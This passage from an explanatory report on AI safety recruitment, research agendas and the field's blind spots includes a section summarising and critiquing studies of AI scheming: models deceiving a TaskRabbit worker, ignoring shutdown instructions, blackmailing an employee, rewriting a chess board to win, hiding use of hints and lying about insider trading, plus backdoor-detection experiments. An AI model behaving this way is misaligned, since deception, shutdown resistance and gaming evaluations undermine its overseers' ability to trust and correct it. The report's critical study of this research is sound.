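One commenter who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes thought that quality had slipped slightly. They said the fourth had more people who were deeply impressive, but also more who were very incompetent. Some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter said that the first programmes drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and once those people had been through MATS, the next applicants were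 bound to be newer to the subject. This explanation doesn't involve status-seekers.

One mentor cared less about whether fellows feared extinction than about whether they wanted to understand intelligence deeply, and was disappointed by how few did. Researchers' motives affect the work more in some jobs than in others. An engineer who builds tests of AI models to somebody else's design may do it just as well for the salary. Habryka's worry is more serious for those who go on to choose research directions, run organisations or hand out grants, because an ambitious person there can do what looks impressive instead of what is useful, and it may be years before anyone notices. One of Kidd's defenders observed that banks and consultancies cope with thousands of ambitious applicants, but admitted that AI safety has much poorer feedback on whether its people are doing any good.

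Commitment to the cause doesn't guarantee a good result either. One commenter helped MIRI find recruits through the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later the participant took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable, and was still there when the commenter wrote. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni did such work at the leading companies. Another 22% worked on safety at for-profit companies, and a sceptic could ask why charities should pay to train staff for rich firms.

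One former fellow suggested giving applicants a short test, without internet access, on questions such as why training by reward might produce a system that seeks power. The test would identify people who had never thought about the subject. But a determined careerist could revise for it in a weekend, and it might turn away a gifted engineer who would have come to care about the risk after working on it for a month. MATS has been considering selecting more strictly for commitment, and one internal memo argues that it should.

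### The missing comparison

The dispute matters more because nobody knows what the programmes achieve. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the result examined what 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, AI Safety Camp and the Horizon fellowship, had published about themselves. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. None had set its measures of success before a programme began, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

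BlueDot had raised $35 million and claimed that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but did not define an impactful role. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. According to that assessment, the camp attracts people already interested in the subject, so those who seemed to make great progress there might not have needed the camp.

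Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had struggled to raise money and so had a stronger reason to seek outside approval. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. One critic answered that funders try to find the best available grant, which is different from measuring a programme's effects.

The evaluator proposed using people who had just missed getting in as a comparison group. Suppose that 18 months after the decision, 70 of the last 100 people admitted are working full-time on AI safety, and so are 55 of the first 100 rejected. The programme could truthfully advertise a 70% placement rate, but it would have raised these people's chances by only about 15 percentage points. In a more elaborate version, called a regression discontinuity design, an evaluator plots everyone's outcome against their application score and looks for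 a jump at the cut-off.

The method works only if people just above and just below the cut-off are alike, and selectors' poor record at predicting performance suggests that they are. In another exercise, a senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that the two who had done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The programmes already have the application scores and could look up most of the jobs and publications online, so the study would be cheap. They would need consent from past applicants or another legal basis for using the data.

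MATS's 2026 applicants show how such a study might work. The 63 people on the waiting list are an obvious comparison group, except for any who were later given a place. But if MATS compared them with the 63 weakest applicants it made offers to, chance could easily produce a gap of 17 percentage points. Combining data from four programmes of the same size would reduce that gap to about nine points.

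More than 560 of the 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and other rejected applicants will have gone to one of its many rivals. The study would therefore compare a place at MATS with applicants' next best option, which may be another fellowship. It would probably find a smaller effect than a comparison with people who had no training, but a funder deciding whether MATS should have more places needs to know that smaller effect.

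Several readers wanted to go further and choose some fellows by lottery. Kidd objected that advanced AI might be only a few years away and that every cohort counted. Mentors volunteer their time and want the best people they can find, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to a lottery, but the evaluator pointed out that none applies to looking up what happened to past applicants. Kidd also said the main aim of MATS was to get people into safety careers sooner. The same study could measure that by comparing how long each group took to find a first job.

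Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that a camp may take 15 people mainly for the best three, who could achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the last applicant admitted with the first one rejected would reveal nothing about those three. The evaluator answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

That may be true of getting a job, but it is less clearly true of what people do afterwards. Marius Hobbhahn had been preparing for a career in AI safety since 2015 and would very likely have had one without MATS, but he says that Apollo Research would not exist without it. A study that only checked whether people worked in the field would miss this effect.

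Even if a programme gets more of its participants into jobs, it may not enlarge the field, because equally good people might have filled the same posts. Żurek thought the real shortages were of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and more junior researchers won't relieve those shortages for years. Readers pointed out that a programme still saves employers time by finding good candidates, and the evaluator agreed that this had some value. Asking employers whom they would have hired instead would help to measure it.

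In response to the criticism, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had previously shown only to funders, with a response rate and the full cost per outcome. It also said it would try to include a comparison group for its next set of participants.

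## Did the route of entry change which problems and methods researchers chose?

Nobody has followed similar people who entered AI safety by different pathways to see what each went on to study. The training programmes' claims lack the same kind of comparison. Research agendas written by people associated with each pathway look very different, but that doesn't establish that essays on reasoning turned people into theorists or that machine-learning degrees turned them into experimenters.

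### An agent inside the world it reasons about

MIRI specialised in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents. Soares and Fallenstein argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that testing alone could not justify trusting a machine smarter than people, because such a machine might find strategies its designers had not imagined. In their example, an evolutionary program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out those computers would not have revealed this solution.

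Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly what problem a generally intelligent machine would be solving and later, once people could build one, why it would solve it. They wanted the kind of theoretical foundation that chess programming already had. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too big to build, but the idea lets programmers understand what their practical shortcuts are approximating.

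The closest thing to one was AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. It rules out programs that its observations contradict and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the rest. No computer could run AIXI, but under some assumptions it provably does reasonably well in any environment a computer could simulate.

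AIXI is separate from its world, like someone playing a video game. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the problems that arise when an agent is part of its world. A robot is smaller than the world around it, so it cannot store a detailed model of even one possible world, and the true world is not among the hypotheses it is choosing between. The world may also contain copies of the robot. Because the robot's decision is itself a fact about the world, it is hard to say what choosing means.

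Suppose the robot can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. To compare the options, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take the $5, then the probability of any outcome *B*, given the choice *A* of taking the $5, is

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*) = 0/0

which is undefined.

Using logical proofs doesn't solve the robot's problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement *S*: "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

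1. Suppose *S* has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. In that case *S* is true. The first half is true because the program took the $5 and got it. The second half is true because the program did not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. The program can prove this about itself.
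4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that anyone who can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.

So *S* does have a proof, and the program takes the $5. Thinking for longer only makes this more certain. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because the program takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. But they still see a general danger that an agent that wrongly believes an option is bad will avoid it, and so may never discover the mistake.

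Progress in this kind of research means stating a problem precisely, or proving that an approach works or fails. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, and MIRI later arranged for the overview to appear in an anthology from the academic publisher Springer. Researchers are still working on the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines an obvious repair to AIXI, which is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

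### Similar worries, tested on real systems

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for a different audience, saying they expected most readers to be technical machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both this paper and *Concrete Problems*. The paper divides the subject into making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, detecting hazards, giving systems the right objectives, and using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI, such as cyberattacks.

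Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals nearly always give researchers something to measure. One hazard they discuss is the backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. For example, a face-recognition system that controls a building's door might work perfectly until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then let that person in. They suggested that some researchers should plant backdoors and others should try to find them. If auditors find 60 of 100 planted backdoors this year and 80 of 100 next year, they have made progress, provided the attackers are still trying as hard. Researchers usually publish results of this kind at machine-learning conferences.

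The two agendas share more problems than one would guess from their methods. Both start from the difficulty of writing down what people value, and both suggest that machines might have to learn it. Both include the goal of building systems that avoid large or irreversible side effects. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention the longstanding MIRI worries that AI systems might come to seek power or preserve themselves, and that a system might learn to deceive the people monitoring it because this wins their approval.

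They disagreed about what to do next. Soares and Fallenstein inferred from cases like the oscillator that even extensive testing could not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that testing on particular cases has limited value, but mostly asked for harder tests, with rarer events and more inventive attackers. They also pointed out that proofs can be wrong. In the nineteenth century Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw for years.

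Some academics also include extinction in their argument. Critch and Krueger, who both worked at university research centres, began *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) by asking what existential risks AI might create over the next century. They then judged 29 existing research directions by how much each might help. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a questionnaire in which machine-learning researchers describe a future scenario where their paper's work could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also state whether their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions or lack a demonstration on leading-edge tasks or models, which would be true of most agent foundations papers.

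### Deciding what to work on

Effective altruism's most characteristic contribution is a way of choosing between research agendas. People who use it ask which work would reduce the risk most, then forecast what will happen and compare the options. They count a more accurate forecast or a better decision as progress, and they tend to publish their results in reports and forum posts.

Forecasts affect which project is the better choice because a project has to finish in time to help. Suppose one project takes six months and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, while another takes three years and would cut it by ten. Assume there is time for the quick one either way. If there is a 50% chance that three years is soon enough, the slow project cuts the risk by five points on average and is the better choice. If the chance is only 10%, it cuts the risk by one point on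 average, and the quick project is better.

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, November 2026) applied similar reasoning on a much larger scale. Jurkovic started from an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 if nobody slowed it down. In many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe would then require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. So Jurkovic advised people in non-technical work to pressure the AI companies, lobby California's government or prepare to lobby Washington after a serious incident. Jurkovic thought most of them were working on plans that would produce results too late.

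The post appeared on LessWrong, so it is not a pure example of EA, but 80,000 Hours used similar reasoning when it turned its attention to AGI in 2025. If the forecast is wrong, people will have dropped slower work that was worth more. Jurkovic still wanted some people to continue technical research in case superintelligence arrived soon anyway.

Hendrycks and colleagues were also interested in forecasting, but as a task for machines. They proposed training models to predict events and testing them on past events, using only data from before those events happened. A machine-learning researcher might build such a model and publish its score rather than make forecasts to decide which career to recommend, as an effective altruist might.

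| | Agent foundations | Machine-learning safety | Forecasting and priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does it mean to reason and choose well from inside the world? | How can learning systems be made to withstand hazards and pursue the right goals? | What is likely to happen, and which work would help most? |
| Method | Definitions and proofs | Experiments and benchmarks | Probability estimates and comparisons |
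| Progress | A precise problem, or a proof that an approach works or fails | A better score on a test that reflects a real danger | A more accurate forecast or a better decision |
| Where results appear | Technical reports, online essays, some academic books | Conference papers | Reports and forum posts |

The last column is not specific to one pathway. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein said they had picked problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specifically useful for alignment, and unsafe to leave to future AI systems. The first two criteria resemble 80,000 Hours' tests of tractability and neglectedness. The same kind of reasoning could lead someone to mathematical logic in 2014 and to lobbying in 2026, so we can predict little about a researcher's methods from the fact that they came through effective altruism.

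### What researchers do now

Very few people now work full-time on agent foundations. McAleese gave each technical organisation in the September 2025 headcount a research area. These are the totals for the organisations still active, counting Apart Research, which appeared twice in one version of the list, only once and at its larger figure:

| Research area | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 200 |
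| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| All other areas | 52 |

McAleese's summary lists miscellaneous work, language models and interpretability as the three largest areas, but the entries list more people under evaluations than under language-model safety. McAleese describes the miscellaneous group as mostly experimental too.

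McAleese gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, whatever they work on. McAleese also treats MIRI's technical research as having ended in 2024, although MIRI continued some of it. Adding back the ten people McAleese had counted there would bring agent foundations to 18, or about 3% of the total.

A spring 2024 survey by the technology company AE Studio found a similar pattern in researchers' opinions. The company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists not doing technical alignment work. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the alignment researchers thought evaluations and interpretability were the most promising areas, followed by practical work on today's kinds of models, such as training them not to deceive. The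 researchers were less enthusiastic about having AI systems solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory.

AE Studio found almost all its participants by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. One reader, who had started the survey and given up, suspected that the sample was mostly junior people who were less involved in the field and valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. They came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The survey took about 15 minutes and earned a $40 donation to charity, or $160 an hour.

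The reply shows that most participants were real researchers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, so roughly a third had between one and two years' experience. Participants who qualified for a donation could choose who received it, and 63 of the 93 choices went to AI Safety Camp or MATS, which suggests the sample had close ties to training programmes. On the other hand, 125 people may have been a quarter of all technical safety researchers at the time, judging by McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025. Even a fairly junior group of that size matters, because its members were choosing what to work on for the next few years.

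Recruiting through LessWrong makes the result more informative in one respect. If reading the site had given people a lasting taste for theory, they should have rated theory highly, but they rated it lowest. AE Studio also had no reason to want this result. It was interested in neglected approaches, most of which it thought would count as theory, and Berg and colleagues warned against concluding that everyone should switch to interpretability. The result still does not rule out some influence from LessWrong, because researchers who had never read the site might have rated theory even lower.

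Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were older. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the researchers and two to one among the effective altruists. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive, and there were only six conservatives across the two surveys. The few women among the researchers were somewhat more likely than the men to want the field to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think researchers need a technical background.

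The effective altruists' answers suggest that not everyone in that pathway is an AI enthusiast. They rated global health, animal welfare, and comparing causes and giving effectively as the most promising areas. When asked to guess other effective altruists' views, they put AI risk and existential risk first. Their average guess for AI risk was 4.43 out of 5, compared with an actual rating of 3.84. Because AE Studio left technical alignment researchers out of this sample, these answers can't show what effective altruists prefer to study once they enter the field.

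AE Studio also found that personality test scores predicted researchers' opinions about alignment better than chance. People who cared less about future rewards were slightly more likely to favour theory, but the correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The survey asked so many questions that a correlation this small could easily have arisen by chance.

### Why experiments took over

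The agendas above differ in date as well as in pathway. Soares and Fallenstein wrote six years before OpenAI released GPT-3, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the year after. It would be fairer to compare MIRI's 2014 agenda with *Concrete Problems*, from 2016. Their methods are still very different, so the arrival of language models cannot explain the whole difference.

FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments about AI risk, and four made a similar complaint about its research. Two of them singled out MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, saying theory was the best anyone could do when there were no highly capable general models to experiment on. With much better models available, he now thought "the best work to do is all empirical".

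Soares and Fallenstein had said much the same in 2014, which suggests that the defence made years later was not just a convenient excuse. They wrote that most of the work of aligning a real system was difficult if not impossible to begin without a working design. Nobody from MIRI was available for the interviews, so the interviewer heard little of its side.

The dates in McAleese's list also fit this explanation. All three organisations in the evaluations category date from 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and nine of the ten interpretability groups date from 2022 or later. Before then, there were few general-purpose AI systems to test for dangerous abilities.

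Hubinger's defence goes a little too far, because some safety experiments were possible by 2017, when *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested learning algorithms in simple environments. MIRI itself had announced a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016, which covered topics similar to those in *Concrete Problems*. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, MIRI cancelled this agenda when two researchers, Jessica and Patrick, left. In such a small organisation, losing two researchers may have affected the choice of method more than years of essays on reasoning did.

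Funders also had opinions about methods. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI but recorded strong reservations about its research. It also gave Hendrycks a fellowship, which he and his colleagues acknowledge in their paper. The fellowship may not have changed what Hendrycks studied, since a foundation can pick people whose work it already likes. But students who noticed which kind of work attracted money had a reason to prefer experiments.

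Jobs probably mattered more than the route of entry. In McAleese's list, the companies Anthropic and Goodfire account for 69 of the 122 people in interpretability, and the UK's AI Security Institute accounts for half of those in evaluations. The three groups still active in agent foundations have eight people in total. A newcomer who likes both theory and experiments but needs a salary will usually end up running experiments. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability partly because the results are tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. The researchers in the survey also predicted one another's ranking of research areas very accurately, so they knew which work their peers respected.

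People's earlier training may explain some apparent effects of the route of entry. Among 719 applicants to two MATS programmes who gave their gender, interest in interpretability was the most skewed towards men and interest in governance the most skewed towards women. The person who reported this thought it might be because software engineers and physicists are mostly men, while women are a majority in the humanities. Similarly, if LessWrong attracts mathematicians, its recruits may choose mathematical problems because of their degrees. A good test would compare people who entered in the same year with similar degrees but by different routes, such as mathematicians who came through LessWrong and those who came through a machine-learning laboratory. Even then, people might have chosen their route because of tastes they already had.

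Part of the shift towards experiments may also have come from theorists leaving the field because they couldn't find jobs, rather than from researchers changing their minds. Surveys of current researchers would miss those who left. But some people clearly did change their minds.

### People who broke the pattern

In the FAR AI interviews, Alex Turner was among the sharpest critics of long, abstract arguments with no basis in experiment, even though he came to the field through Yudkowsky's novel, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and MIRI's reading guide, the route that seems most likely to produce a theorist. Bostrom had warned against using reinforcement learning to align an AGI, because it would train the system to maximise its reward and so to seize control of the reward signal. Turner answered that some systems trained this way might behave like that, but that this is not a fundamental property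 of the method and needs to be tested by experiment.

Neel Nanda, who also started with Yudkowsky's novel, chose interpretability. Marius Hobbhahn, who started with Bostrom's book, runs one of the three organisations that McAleese lists under evaluations. The direct argument doesn't include a method for studying the risk, so someone persuaded by it still has to choose one.

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, seems to fit the expected pattern better. But he was interested in agency before he connected it with AI or noticed MIRI's similar work, so he seems to have been drawn to the pathway by an existing interest more than taught that interest there.

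Dan Hendrycks is equally hard to classify. He wrote an academic agenda for machine-learning researchers, but someone who later worked at Open Philanthropy had steered him towards AI, and the foundation later helped to fund him. If his agenda counts as evidence for the machine-learning pathway, it should probably also count as evidence for the effective altruism pathway.

The careers of a few successful people show that a route of entry doesn't commit anyone to a method, but they can't show how often researchers change methods.

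### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI itself departed furthest from the pattern. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists three objectives the institute adopted in 2023: to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain its views to a wide audience, and to continue some research. MIRI later told its newsletter readers that public communication and policy change had become its top priority.

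MIRI gave two reasons. It thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. It also had some hope that governments might act, because the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction. Neither reason has much to do with how its staff entered the field.

Most readers welcomed the announcement, but some had doubts. One wondered whether people whom MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could switch to work requiring quite different skills. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Someone else asked why an organisation that wanted to convince decision-makers published its main views on LessWrong instead of in journals. A defender answered that academic publishing is ten to a hundred times slower than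 the press, and that forum posts reach officials surprisingly often. A fair reply from the questioner's side was that MIRI had held these views for decades and so had had plenty of time to publish them.

According to a member of MIRI's communications team, by the end of 2024 the institute had a new technical governance team and was doing much less alignment research than before. The change also appears in McAleese's lists, which in 2024 drop MIRI's ten technical researchers and add MIRI to the non-technical organisations, with five people working on advocacy.

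In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-author of the 2014 agenda, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the book became a bestseller, that it won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

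So Soares, who came through a single pathway, worked first on formal problems about ideal agents and later on a campaign for government action. His standard of evidence hardly changed. In 2014 he and Fallenstein wrote that a system that merely seemed aligned would not be good enough, because people also needed a solid formal understanding of why they could trust it. In *The Problem* (2025), Rob Bensinger, Soares and colleagues argue that building superintelligence with anything like current understanding would probably lead to human extinction. A researcher who thinks experiments can make AI safe enough may agree with much of MIRI's description of the danger and still reject its demand for a halt.

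## What has the field overlooked because of whom it recruited?

Soares and Turner changed their minds about methods after they joined, but a field can still miss things that few of its members learned to look for. Critics say AI safety has several blind spots, and they often blame the way it recruits. It is fairly easy to show that hardly anyone is doing a certain kind of work, but much harder to show that recruitment is the reason. Funders may not pay for the work, it may be too difficult, or people may have decided to leave it to others.

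### A closed community

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into this group. They studied its career advice and web forums, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions, according to the Center's notice of a talk by Ahmed. In their view, the group's recruiting and research reinforced each other, and members who took jobs in companies, universities and government spread its ideas.

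In one thought experiment, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on reducing risks from AI. The student gets a job building language models and reads papers on AI safety forums in the evenings. Everyone the student trusts agrees about the danger, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if they got their views from one another.

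Suppose an adviser who has studied the question is four times as likely to call AI dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. If three advisers who studied it separately all call AI dangerous, a student who started at even odds should move to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If two of them were only repeating the third, the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80%.

In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a 2025 article for the AI publication Transformer, Celia Ford described how researchers and funders cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some of them live together, date one another and work in the same few buildings. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Ford disclosed that it is also Transformer's main funder.

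Some people in the field agree with much of this. Of the 17 experts in FAR AI's interviews, eight called the field too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. One of the 17, Holly Elmore, suspected that rationalists had kept the field small on purpose because they wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard story of an AI takeover than he had expected, though everyone he spoke to accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk.

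Recruitment is only one possible cause of the insularity. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". People whom computer science departments would not take seriously had little choice but to talk to one another.

One reader of Transformer thought most of Ford's criticism was a few years out of date, because recruiters now look well beyond rationalists and effective altruists. BlueDot, for instance, buys advertisements on LinkedIn. The same reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Ahmed and her colleagues made no such comparison because they set out to describe a single community in depth. Climate scientists also have career advisers, forecasts, prizes and friends in the same line of work. The *First Monday* article explains how a false belief could survive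 in AI safety, but showing that any particular belief is false would take other evidence.

### Reading intentions into AI behaviour

Research on scheming is a more specific test of the charge. An AI system schemes if it secretly and strategically pursues goals that people did not want it to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

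Those attempts began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimp called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimp, Nim, might one day interpret for other apes in the jungle. But Terrace recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his most famous sentence, which was 16 signs long, Nim begged for an orange over and over, with no grammar. When Terrace published these results, funders abandoned the whole subject.

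Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming is repeating several of the same mistakes, including relying on anecdotes. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

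Another mistake is leaving out control conditions. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to get as many answers right as possible and then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes keeps working, they may conclude that it is trying to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If a model ignores the shutdown instruction 10% of the time and the dessert instruction 9% of the time, it is probably just bad at handling contradictions. If it ignores the dessert instruction only 1% of the time, its behavior in the shutdown test needs another explanation.

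They also complain that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler account would do. In one well-known study, a model blackmailed an employee to achieve its goal, but the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had few other ways to succeed. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail in a scenario that steers it that way, but is little evidence of how often it would do so otherwise.

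Not all the evidence is this weak. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. They also understate one result, from a test of whether models given a hint about the right answer would disclose using it. They first report that the models mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of cases. Later, when they argue that the result might mean little, they write that the models failed to mention it in 20 to 30% of cases. These two statements contradict each other, and the first is much harder to dismiss as chance.

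The researchers they criticise had already conceded part of the case. In one study, a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then lied about it. The study presented this as an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how common such behaviour was. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find out whether something dangerous is possible. AI researchers also have an advantage over the Gardners because they often release their code and data, so sceptics can rerun an experiment thousands of times with the story changed. The criticism applies to studies from before mid-2025, so it cannot settle what newer models do.

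Summerfield and colleagues partly blame the people who do this research. Most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who belong to a tight-knit community that expects superintelligence soon. Someone who is worried about rogue AI may be quick to see signs of it.

However, the comparison with ape research weakens that explanation. The ape researchers had no connection with Yudkowsky or effective altruism, but they made the same mistakes. A thrilling hypothesis, affection for the animal, and the hope of fame were enough to mislead them. Terrace, who exposed the problem, had started out as a believer himself.

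One might even have expected rationalist recruits to do better, because Yudkowsky's story of the flour beetles was a warning against this kind of mistake. But Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the field still makes it. In a comment on the EA Forum, he accused the field of assuming that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with one point of view and a history of struggling to survive. He pointed out that even the ideal rational agent began as a simplified model of a human being. If he is right, people who learned about AI from the theory of agents may have replaced one humanlike picture of AI with another.

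### Peer review and rediscovery

As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence for scheming had been formally peer reviewed. Krueger had complained about the habit of skipping peer review in 2023, after several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside academia to write up their work for machine-learning conferences. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he said that strangers might have useful expertise, they replied that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

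Krueger concluded that funders should make grants depend on publishing. He also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who do not publish protect themselves from competition, because newcomers have to come to them and more skilled researchers cannot easily show that their work is wrong or out of date.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that anybody can read a forum post for free. Another offered two simpler explanations of why researchers do not publish: academic papers might not be worth the time, or researchers might overestimate the effort because formatting papers and answering reviewers is boring. A third had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper about it, and had instead written to neuroscientists directly. This researcher was confident that more of them knew the work than would have if it had appeared in their journals. A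 fourth replied that hardly anyone is so energetic, and warned that people easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would quickly show that they are duplicating work they have never read.

Ford reports that academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that eager newcomers to interpretability ignore the main academic conferences and so reinvent existing methods. Two of these academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in a 2024 paper that the subject was so popular because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

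Ford did not name a method that anyone had rediscovered, so it is hard to judge how much effort this has wasted. When a field attracts many students quickly, many of its members will not have read the older papers, wherever the students come from. Experts can also be unfamiliar with safety research. Most of those in Severin Field's survey had at best heard of instrumental convergence, one of the safety field's basic ideas.

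Peer review has its own problems. Marius Hobbhahn told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewing is unpaid, and some overworked academics now have ChatGPT do it. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds post their papers online before review, so recruiting more of them would not necessarily bring back the slower habits that critics miss. It might also be unnecessary, since another of Ford's readers said that most MATS fellows already publish at a main conference.

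Some results never reach a reviewer. A former OpenAI employee described a large internal process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. The employee said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers from any background would face the same pressure.

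### Social science and present harms

In 2022 the quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson took a year's leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. According to Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Aaronson had believed until a few months earlier that the two subjects were more or less the same, but then learned that their communities "despise each other".

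AI ethics is mainly about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Two of FAR AI's interviewees thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss these harms because extinction would be so much worse. One of them, Adam Gleave, argued that the technical problems are often the same. Stopping a language model from producing abuse is a good test of whether anyone can control what it does, and ethics and safety researchers both want independent audits. Some environmentalists care most about birds and others about sea levels, but they do not usually treat one another as enemies.

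Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) go further in *AI going rogue?* and call for attention to move from worst cases to the social and technical conditions in which people use AI.

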